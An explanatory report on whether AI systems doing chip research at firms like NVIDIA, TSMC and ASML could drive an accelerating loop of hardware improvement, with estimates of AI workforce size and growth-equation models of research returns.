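# Hardware-mediated intelligence explosion: AI doing chip research and the growth of the AI population

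## What the claim says, and how chips are designed and made

A hardware-mediated intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve computer chips and, by doing so, enlarge their own workforce. An AI model is software, and a company that has the software can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. If those copies can do the work of chip researchers, better chips mean more researchers, who can go on to improve the chips again. The loop has four steps:

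1. AI instances (running copies of an AI model, each doing one stream of work) do research on chips.
2. The research leads to chips that give more compute, or capacity for calculation, per dollar.
3. The same spending on chips therefore runs more AI instances.
4. The larger AI population, meaning the number of instances running at one time, does more chip research.

The researcher Carl Shulman explained the intuition behind the third step in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. If an AI worker can substitute for a person, twice as many computers can run two such workers, which can take on different design problems.

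As a made-up example, suppose that $1 billion of chips runs 100,000 AI instances, all doing chip research, and that their work eventually doubles the compute a dollar buys. The next $1 billion of chips then runs 200,000 instances, but they face a harder job because the easiest improvements have already been made. Much of the dispute about the loop is over whether the number of instances grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

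The loop can keep speeding up only under three conditions:

- Chip progress must rise with the number of researchers.
- Chips must not become harder to improve too quickly.
- Chips must still have room to improve.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A thousand brilliant designers waiting for the same test chip may get little further than ten would, and no number of designers could improve a chip that is already at its physical limit.

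A weaker version of the loop already exists. Chip designers depend on computationally demanding software, and better chips run that software faster. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that this has not led to runaway improvement, which is a fair warning against assuming that any feedback loop must explode. It is weaker evidence about a loop in which AI does the chip research, because in the existing loop better chips speed up only the designers' tools. Shulman told Patel that people currently do the work of designing chips, and that computer time is not the main cost. Faster tools help those people somewhat but do not add to their number. An AI that could replace them would make compute the main input to the research for the first time.

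### Training, running, and two ways to get more compute

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these it can do per second.

AI companies use compute for training and inference. In training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, over enormous quantities of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model on actual tasks. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload on AI chips.

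The size of the AI population depends on the compute available for inference, but extra compute can also go into training. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article for general readers, notes that doubling total compute doubles the amount available for each use. The company can then run twice as many copies, and the model can be smarter. The four steps count instances of a fixed model, which is simpler to reason about but leaves out the gain from a smarter model. The count therefore probably understates what better chips would add to AI research capacity.

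A company can get more compute by buying more chips, or by buying chips that give more compute for the money. Only the second reflects better hardware quality, which here means compute per dollar spent on chips. The two are easy to confuse because spending is growing so fast. NVIDIA (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. Even if hardware quality had not changed over that year, NVIDIA's data center customers would have bought more than twice as much compute as before. This kind of growth depends on investors and customers and can happen without any chip research.

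Because hardware quality is measured per dollar, a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much leaves it unchanged. A cheaper way of making the same chip raises it, and so does a price cut. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, NVIDIA earned $130 billion of operating income on $216 billion of revenue, so its customers pay far more than its products cost to supply. A change in that margin would change compute per dollar without any new discovery. Conversely, if a designer kept the whole gain from a better chip as profit, its customers could run no more AI instances than before.

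Sometimes the right unit for measuring progress is the whole system rather than the chip. NVIDIA cites outside measurements in which one of its recent systems cut the cost of generating text by a factor of up to 35 compared with its older Hopper generation. That is a best case, and the gains are largest in tasks that need quick responses. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to designing processors, networking, memory and software together, so some of what looks like hardware progress is software progress.

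### Who does the research

No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish. The research that raises hardware quality happens in at least three different kinds of firm, and an AI workforce would have to contribute to all of them to get the full benefit.

NVIDIA designs chips but owns no chip factories. Its engineers decide what circuits go on a chip, how the computing units connect to memory, and how thousands of chips work together as one machine. Shulman told Patel that NVIDIA then sends files of instructions to a manufacturer, which produces the chips. NVIDIA had about 42,000 employees at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, of whom 31,000 worked in research and development. The 31,000 figure overstates the number of people improving chips, since more than half of the company's engineers work on software. NVIDIA's rivals in design include Amazon, Alphabet and Huawei, whose internal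 teams design AI chips for their own use.

Better chip design can get more calculation out of existing manufacturing processes. Shulman gave the example of automating the work of NVIDIA's 10,000 or more designers, at a time when the company was smaller, and running the equivalent of a million designers. He expected this to deliver fairly quickly the improvements that existing processes allow. Going beyond those processes takes research by the manufacturer.

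NVIDIA relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips, though Samsung makes some of its wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which chips are built. TSMC manufactures other companies' designs and has never sold a chip of its own. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and it ended the year with more than 90,000 employees. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts its share of the world's advanced chips at 90%.

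TSMC's research concerns the manufacturing process: the long sequence of physical and chemical steps that forms transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and wires them together. TSMC spent 6.5% of its revenue on research and development in 2025, about NT$246 billion. Its work that year gives a fair idea of what process research involves:

- On its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2025, engineers worked on reliability, on the performance of transistors and wiring, and on yield, the share of chips that come out working. Higher yield means more usable chips from the same wafer.
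- For a later process, A16, they moved the wiring that carries power to the back of the chip. This improves speed, power use and density under the same design dimensions.
- For A14, the generation after that, they were still setting up the basic manufacturing steps.
- In packaging, they developed ways to join several processors and stacks of memory into one unit. NVIDIA uses one of these methods, CoWoS, for its own products.

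Some of this research happens in a central organisation that develops new processes, and some happens in the factories, where engineers improve those already in use.

TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and MacroPolo lists ASML as the only supplier of EUV machines. A standard EUV machine costs €170–200 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and the newest type, High-NA, costs about €350 million. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. The money went to the next lithography systems, machines that inspect and measure wafers, equipment for packaging, and software (*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*).

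One of ASML's recent results is hard to classify as either better chips or more chips. Its current standard EUV machine processes 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than the previous model's 160. The chips need not be any better, but each expensive machine handles more of them, which lowers the cost of this step for every chip. If buyers receive some of that saving, a dollar buys more compute, and the improvement counts as hardware quality under the definition used here.

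The supply chain extends beyond these three firms. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Cadence and Synopsys sell the software that designers use, and companies such as Applied Materials make other factory equipment. Progress in one part of the chain can achieve little without progress in the next. For example, doubling a processor's calculation speed gains almost nothing if its memory cannot deliver the data in time. An AI workforce with access only to NVIDIA's design files could improve a good deal, but further progress would eventually have to wait for improvements elsewhere in the industry.

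### The chip technology loop

The general idea of machines improving machines is much older than modern AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

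Good's argument works the same way whichever part of the machine gets better. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill quote it in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by a research institute in Oxford, and then separate three loops that could produce the effect:

- In the **software loop**, AI improves AI software. This includes the algorithms that train models, the data, and techniques that get more out of a model after training.
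- In the **chip technology loop**, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then turns out better chips.
- In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots make more chips. They mine and transport the raw materials, build the factories and run them.

In this report, a hardware-mediated intelligence explosion is one driven by the chip technology loop. As Forethought defines this loop, AI takes over only the cognitive work, so the loop needs no robots. It still needs people and machines to carry out the physical steps.

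Shulman told Patel that a company can apply better AI software to every chip it already owns, whereas a better chip design affects only chips made afterwards. He therefore considered software more disruptive and expected it to lead. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect AI to automate software research first, and they think chip research matters most when combined with the other loops.

They call their division into three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary, and the chip technology loop in particular combines activities that run at different speeds. A factory can often start printing a new NVIDIA design without delay. ASML's improvements reach the chips only after someone has built and installed the new machines. Basic research on materials can take longer still.

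"Hardware loop" sometimes means something broader. In the version 80,000 Hours describes, AI workers earn revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI workers. Research also improves each generation of chips, but much of the growth comes from the rising budget. If AI workers become valuable, growth in the real world will probably come from both spending and research. The third step of the chip technology loop holds spending fixed for clarity, so any growth in the AI population has to come from research. We can then ask whether research could sustain the loop by itself.

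"Explosion" here means growth that accelerates for a time, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. For example, an AI population's first doubling might take 24 months, its second 18 and its third 13.5, each three quarters as long as the last. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling would take 24 months. A single jump in the pace of progress is not enough to count as an explosion. Forethought distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI first takes over the research, from the period after it, when progress slows down again if the loop is too weak.

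The claim does not depend on infinite growth. If the doubling times of 24, 18 and 13.5 months kept shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight years, which is impossible for any stock of chips. An equation that reaches infinity on a particular date has left out some constraint, perhaps the time a factory needs or the physical limits of a chip, and must become inaccurate before that date. The loop could still produce five or six doublings, each faster than the last, before it stalled. The AI population would then be 32 or 64 times its original size, which would still count as an explosion in the sense used here.

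## How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

The earlier figure of 100,000 AI instances on $1 billion of chips was made up. A real estimate starts from the chips already in place:

**instances = installed compute × share used for running models × utilisation ÷ compute per second that one instance needs**

None of the four inputs is known precisely, and the last one is the most uncertain.

**Installed compute.** Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after the NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, rates each chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ per second. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times as high, so it counts as 2.3 H100s.

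A reasonable round number for the world's deployed AI compute in mid-2026 is 40 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported an estimate that more than 60 very large data centers have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of 44 million, though some of the sites were still under construction, so the two numbers may not match exactly. A second method gives a lower total. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12–16 million were running, because installation takes time. The stock was roughly tripling each year, which would bring 16 million to about 30 million by July.

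OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for running models (inference) and the other half for research and development, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). I assume that half of the world's AI compute also goes to running models, which is probably too high because many AI chips do work unrelated to AI workers, such as choosing what to show people on Instagram.

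**Utilisation** is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5–30% for inference. The example below uses 10%.

**Compute per instance.** Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100–600 billion operations per token. At 200 billion operations per token and 50 tokens per second, one instance needs 10¹³ operations per second. A much larger model could need ten times as much, or 10¹⁴.

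Forty million H100-equivalents can do 8 × 10²² operations per second at peak. Half of that capacity is available for running models, and at 10% utilisation it delivers 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. The stock can therefore run 400 million of the lighter instances or 40 million of the heavier ones.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor, currently limits how many AI chips the industry can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments to estimate chip production from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They got tens to hundreds of millions of agents for the most capable models (their labour figures imply about 33–167 million) and about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

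They count chips through the end of 2027, so their stock is much larger than the example's, and they assign all of it to agents. Even so, their range for the best models is well below 400 million. The heavier instance is probably more accurate for those models.

Memory may explain much of the gap. To produce each new token, an agent working on a long task has to consult a long record of what it has already read and written. The chip can spend most of its time fetching that record while its calculating units sit idle. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. In the formula, a memory bottleneck lowers utilisation.

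### From instances to human workers

An instance can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. On hours alone, each instance counts as 4.2 workers.

Speed is harder to compare because models often use far more tokens than a person would need for the same job. Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is about 8 tokens per second. An instance producing 50 tokens per second generates them six times as fast. On software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens per second, the job would take between about half an hour and five and a half hours. An instance that never stops would then do the weekly work of 0.8 to 7.6 people.

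| Compute per instance (operations per second) | Instances | Workers, counting hours only | Workers, counting hours and speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ | 40 million | 170 million | 30–300 million |
| 10¹³ | 400 million | 1.7 billion | 300 million–3 billion |

The estimates span a factor of 100, even before accounting for the quality of the work, and they apply only to tasks that the AI can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Kelly Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work in November 2026, and that none met its standard for employees. Carl Shulman told Patel in 2023 that companies might at first use thousands of weaker AIs to equal one human worker. If it took 1,000 of the heavier instances to replace one chip engineer, the world's entire stock of chips would supply the equivalent of only 40,000 engineers.

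Epoch AI's estimate for a single company, OpenAI, is just as uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, and estimated about 19 trillion tokens per day by combining a figure based on those chips with one based on the number of ChatGPT messages. Dividing by the 240,000 tokens of a human working day gives 80 million workers, while using the METR tasks gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method divides the available compute by a guess at the human brain's (10¹⁵ operations per second) and would give only about 100,000. I put less weight on that method because current AI software need not use the same amount of computation as a brain to do the same job.

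Shulman used a much simpler illustration. He noted that existing factories made tens of millions of advanced AI chips per year, and asked what would happen if each chip did the work of 40 people. About a factor of four comes from working longer hours. The other factor of ten comes from quality, since Shulman imagined AIs that matched the best people in the world, had far more education and never lost focus. The workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Shulman was describing software with no major weaknesses, which he did not claim existed in 2023. He argued that an intelligence explosion would begin well before AI got that good.

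In the example above, each H100-equivalent used for inference runs 2 or 20 instances and does the work of about 1.5 to 150 people. Shulman's figure of 40 falls inside this range, but most of his multiplier comes from superior ability, while most of the upper end here comes from running many instances on one chip.

NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML together employ fewer than 200,000 people, many of whom do no research. One percent of even the lowest figure in the table is 300,000 AI workers. If AI could do chip research well, the world would already have enough chips to run more AI chip researchers than there are human ones.

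Those chips may be hard to obtain. OpenAI, the largest user among the leading AI developers, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's operating compute. Customers also compete for that compute, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that assigned a million instances to chip research would have to turn away paying customers, at least until the research produced benefits.

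### How fast the AI population could grow

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the AI population could grow about 25-fold per year. The estimate multiplies two trends: the compute available for inference has grown about 2.5-fold per year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold per year.

Growth of 25 times is 4.6 doublings, and extra compute provides 1.3 of them, or a little under 30%. The rest comes mostly from better software. The extra compute itself comes mainly from buying more chips, since AI chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective per year, or 0.4 doublings, according to Epoch AI. On these numbers, better chips account for about 8% of the growth.

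At 30% per year, the number of instances that a dollar's worth of chips can run doubles every 2.6 years, which is a slow starting point for the chip technology loop. Chip progress would have to be about nine times as fast to match a tenfold yearly gain from software. Rising prices can also keep the improvement from reaching buyers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, enough to cancel a typical year's improvement for renters.

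I think the 25-fold estimate is somewhat too high as a count of instances. The tenfold fall in cost is based largely on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Some of that fall reflects cheaper computing, which the estimate also counts under hardware. Removing a 30% hardware gain would lower the estimate to about 19-fold. The estimate also assumes a fixed level of ability, so a company gets the full increase only if it keeps running models that are just as good as last year's. If it moves to a larger model each year, the number of instances will grow more slowly.

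Forethought regards 25-fold as a conservative figure for the increase in AI research effort, because newer models would also be smarter. It estimates that techniques for improving models after their main training could raise the figure to 75-fold. That may be right, but research effort is a different quantity from the number of workers at a fixed level of ability.

More recent data suggest that the compute term has held up. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 per year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

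However, counting operations may miss part of the improvement in chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared the growth of 8-bit compute with the growth in how much agent work the same chips could do. Compute grew 2.6× and capacity for agent work grew 4.6×, so each unit of compute came to support about 1.8 times as much agent work. Better memory and faster links between chips can raise the AI population in this way without adding any operations per second. My 8% is therefore probably an underestimate, though I would need price data to say by how much.

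### More instances, faster instances or a larger model

If a new generation of chips gives eight times the compute for the same money, a company could run eight times as many copies of its model, run the same number of copies eight times as fast, or switch to a model that needs eight times as much compute per token. It could also use the whole gain by combining these, running twice as many copies, each twice as fast, of a model that needs twice as much compute per token.

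Extra instances are most useful when the work divides easily. A thousand of them could each examine a different layout for part of a chip. They help less with a stubborn fault in a circuit, where an engineer has to see the result of one fix before trying the next. Faster instances would shorten that kind of work, but an instance can only be sped up so far, because doing so usually means spreading it over more chips, which then spend more of their time exchanging data.

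A larger model may be the best use of the compute, but the company has to train it first. Forethought argues that a group of smarter AIs will often achieve far more than a group of older AIs twice its size. It cites human researchers, who differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. This is suggestive, but nobody knows whether a given increase in a model's size produces a similar difference. Forethought also observes that practical applications tend to use models close to the best available, so users seem to value ability over the number of AIs.

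If companies used every hardware gain for larger models, the AI population would not grow, but the companies might still get much more research done.

### Can numbers replace ability?

The simplest models of the loop treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The philosopher Toby Ord has remarked that such models describe a labour explosion. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they imply some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and I agree.

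Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do, and raising it is like adding more researchers. The tasks are complements, so a huge amount of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

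The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show the total research output of 1,000 human researchers combined with different amounts of AI labour. AI labour is counted by how many researchers it could replace on the tasks it can do, and output is also given in human researchers. The calculation uses the paper's value of 0.61 for how easily tasks substitute for one another, where 0 would mean not at all.

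| AI labour added | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | 4,200 | 10,000 |
| 90,000 | 5,400 | 64,000 |
| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, making its workforce ten times larger raises output by less than a third. Even unlimited AI labour cannot raise output above 5,900, because 1,000 people still have to do the other half. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the ceiling would be 2,000.

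Output also eventually stops growing if AI learns to do more tasks but the supply of AI labour stays fixed. With 9,000 units of AI labour, output reaches 10,000 once AI can do 90% of the tasks. It stays there even if AI learns to do the rest, because the same compute is spread over more tasks and the total supply of human and AI labour has not changed.

The example of Radford and the students slightly understates the value of having many workers. Shulman told Patel that weaker AIs can partly make up for their weaknesses, for example by producing many answers and taking a majority vote, or by searching through far more possibilities than a person could. This works best when good answers are easy to recognise. Thousands of mediocre attempts at a circuit may be useful if software can quickly check each one, but much less so if the only test is to manufacture the chip, or if the hard part is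 deciding what to work on.

Tadepalli also estimated whether capability or efficiency is the tighter constraint on progress in AI software research. The main evidence on capability was METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with 50% reliability, which has doubled every four to seven months. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations, and an explosion occurred in 49%. Tadepalli holds physical compute fixed and models only software, so the 49% is not a forecast for the chip technology loop. But better chips would add AI labour much as efficiency does, so they would ease the tighter constraint if Tadepalli is right that it is the number of AI workers.

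I am less confident that this holds for chip research. METR's measure comes from software and research tasks done on a computer, and AI could improve quickly at those while making little progress on the parts of chip research done in a factory or laboratory. Chip research would then look more like the table's left-hand column, where adding AI workers soon stops making much difference.

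## When each round of chip research speeds up the next

Suppose that people have been doubling the speed of chips every two years, and that AI then takes over all of the research. The first doubling by AI also takes two years. The AI researchers now run on chips that are twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next one three. The times add up to a finite total:

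**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years**

On this model, chips would pass any given speed before the end of the fourth year.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes the model to the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The original essay, Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), has the same idea in a more realistic form. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that a fixed sum of money bought new machines each year to work alongside human computer scientists. Write L for the total research effort, H for compute per dollar and s for yearly spending. Solomonoff's two equations are then:

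- dL/dt = s · H. The workforce grows each year by the amount spent times the compute a dollar buys.
- (dH/dt) / H = A · L. The percentage growth rate of compute per dollar is proportional to the size of the workforce.

L and H both start at 1, and Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human scientists alone would double H every four years. If one year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price (s = 1), L reaches infinity after 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth it takes 21.51. (Solving the equations exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because people keep improving chips in the meantime and the same money buys more computing power every year.

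Solomonoff thought the middle case was plausible. Ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost about $100 million after forty more years of progress, and a budget of $10 million a year would then lead to infinity in about 11 years. He did not expect a literal infinity, and predicted only that the scientific workforce would grow at least 100-fold in that time. He doubted the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling at a steady exponential rate. That fall had needed a radically new technology every so often, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and expecting undiscovered technologies to continue it was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

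The model depends on researchers who run on the chips rather than just use them as tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, roughly estimated the difference this makes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers ten years older, chips would double about every 19 months instead of every 18, and that with computers from ten years in the future, they would double about every 17. But if the engineers were themselves software and were moved to chips six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast. A technical impasse that took ten years of their working time would then last only about two months on the calendar. The scenario also requires the engineers' robots and sensors to speed up, and Yudkowsky called it not the least bit realistic. In an earlier message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he likewise described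 it as an illustration and said that nothing justified assuming endless doublings.

In the comments on the 2008 essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the model left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. The objection is fair, in particular because the series of 2, 1 and ½ years assumes that the tenth doubling takes no more work than the first.

### How much weaker chip progress could be

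In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how far this assumption could be relaxed. He began with a model in which computer speed V grows exponentially with the total stock of knowledge W. A fixed number of people add to W at a steady rate, so speed doubles at regular intervals. If computers do the research instead, and add to W at a rate proportional to their speed, V reaches infinity in a finite time.

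Moravec considered this too optimistic. It would be right if inventions always multiplied each other's effects, as when an algorithm halves the work and a new circuit technology doubles the number of gates in a given space. But some inventions make earlier ones obsolete, so Moravec also tried V = W², where twice the knowledge gives four times the speed. A fixed group of people who had worked for ten years would then need another ten to make chips four times as fast, and twenty more to do it again. Their percentage progress would keep slowing down. When computers do the research, however, V still reaches infinity in a finite time, whereas with V = W it only grows exponentially.

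Moravec squared W because he expected each computer to improve in proportion to knowledge and the number of computers to grow in the same way. Half of the effect therefore comes from making more chips, which is part of the chip production loop. In this example, better chips alone would give V = W and no acceleration.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave a more precise boundary for when growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power, any power above 1 is enough, though the date can be far off. When x starts at 1 and time is in years, x reaches infinity in 1 year for a power of 2, 10 years for 1.1 and 100 years for 1.01. Moravec also found a narrow band between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity. At a rate of x · (1 + log x), x outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity.

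This band matters more than it may seem, because real research proceeds in rounds. Ord shows that if every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can accelerate but cannot reach infinity, no matter how much each round contributes.

### The growth equation

Moravec's "knowledge" is hard to measure. Economists have a more practical way to describe research that becomes harder as it goes on, which comes from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Applied to chips, it is:

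**dH/dt = δ · L^λ · H^(1−β)**

The symbols mean the following:

- **H** is hardware quality, or compute per dollar spent on chips, and **dH/dt** is how fast it is rising.
- **L** is research effort, the amount of research labour working on chips at one time.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each unit of labour is. It sets the overall pace.
- **λ** (lambda) is the parallel-work exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.
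- **β** (beta) is the difficulty exponent. It is easiest to understand after dividing both sides by H, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

**growth rate of H = δ · L^λ · H^(−β)**

If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves chips by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time chips become twice as good. This version of the equation describes human chip research, where better chips do not add researchers. Any positive β then means that growth slows unless the team keeps adding researchers.

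Now let AI do all the research. With a fixed budget for chips, doubling H doubles the number of instances the budget can run, so L is proportional to H. Write L = c · H, where c is a constant, and substitute:

**growth rate of H = δ · c^λ · H^(λ−β)**

As chips improve, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research are **r = λ/β**, so growth accelerates exactly when r is greater than 1.

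The table shows four cases, all with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes two years.

| β | r | Length of the first four doublings (years) | Time until chips are about 1,000 times better (ten doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | infinite | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 years |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2,046 years |

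With β = 0, the equation reproduces the series attributed to Solomonoff. With β = 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, and the doubling times sum to a limit of about 4.7 years. With β = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With β = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so H grows linearly.

When β = 0.2, research gets harder but growth still accelerates. Each doubling takes about 15% more work than the one before, so a team of fixed size would take longer each time. But the AI workforce also doubles each time, and twice the workers can do 1.15 times the work in 57% of the time. "Ideas are getting harder to find" is therefore not enough to rule out acceleration, unless they get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

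An r just above 1 would be hard to distinguish from an r just below it. If β is 0.9, growth accelerates and would become infinite in about 30 years, whereas at 1.1 it keeps slowing. But making chips 1,000 times better would take 15 years with β at 0.9, 20 years at exactly 1 and 28 years at 1.1. Physical limits might well take effect before the difference became dramatic.

### What r measures

The threshold is 1 for a reason that applies beyond chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the example of a system with 200 units of input that produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output. Inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing them by another 1% takes 4 units, so output has to double to 40 to maintain that growth rate. If output rises to 80, inputs grow by 2%.

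In the chip equation, the input is all the research ever done. When λ = 1, H eventually grows in proportion to that total raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.2, doubling the total gives five doublings of H, and with β = 2 it gives half a doubling. For smaller λ, the power is λ/β if research effort has been growing at a steady percentage rate. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of chip research without measuring λ and β separately. The power of 2 in Moravec's V = W² is also an r.

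Ord defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, the power to which H is raised in dH/dt once AI does the research. Ord's r and the r used here pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ, so readers have to convert between them. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, Ord's r is 1.8 and the r used here is 5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold by adding up the paths through which an improvement affects later ones. The paper is about AI software, but its method also applies to chips. Suppose chips become 1% better. This directly changes dH/dt by (1 − β)%, and it also increases the AI workforce by 1%, which adds λ%. Growth sustains its own acceleration if the two effects together exceed 1%, which happens when λ is greater than β.

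The same method applies when one link in the loop is weak. If NVIDIA kept part of every gain as profit, for example, chips with 1% more compute for the same manufacturing cost might add only 0.5% to the AI workforce. The indirect effect would then be half as large, and λ would have to be more than twice β for each round of chip research to speed up the next.

### More researchers or faster ones

The four cases all assume λ = 1. This is natural if better chips make each researcher faster, because someone who works twice as fast needs half the time and has nobody new to coordinate with. It is less natural if companies use better chips to run more researchers. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, r falls to 2.5, and the limit moves from 4.7 years to about 10.7. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, growth slows down, whereas it would accelerate if λ were 1. A company would therefore have a reason to use some of its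 hardware gains to make its researchers faster.

Solomonoff expected that multiplying a large machine's capacity by some number would multiply its scientific output by much more, which would make λ greater than 1. His reason was that the parts of one machine could share all their information in full detail, whereas human scientists communicate mostly in words, which limits how much they can share. This seems optimistic for today's AI instances, which also communicate largely in words. But it suggests that a value of λ measured on human teams may be too low for AI.

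### What the derivation assumes

Several simplifications went into the step from the growth equation to the rule that r must exceed 1:

- Spending on chips is fixed, and so is the share of chips that does chip research. If the budget grew, the workforce would grow faster than H.
- AI software is fixed. Each instance always needs the same amount of compute and does work of the same quality.
- New chips replace all the old ones at once. In reality it takes time for a better design to reach the data centres, and old chips stay in use.
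- AI does all the research. If 1,000 people work alongside AI equal to another 100, doubling the AI adds only 9% to the workforce.
- Researchers are the only input. They never run short of test wafers, laboratory equipment or money for experiments.
- λ and β never change, however good chips become.

Fixed spending and fixed software make the loop look weaker than it would probably be. The other assumptions mostly make it look stronger.

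Solomonoff's original equations give an idea of how much the third assumption matters, because in them new machines join the old ones instead of replacing them. Once the AI workforce is large, it grows only in proportion to the square root of H. Each doubling of H then takes about 71% as long as the last, rather than 50%, so growth still accelerates, but substantially less.

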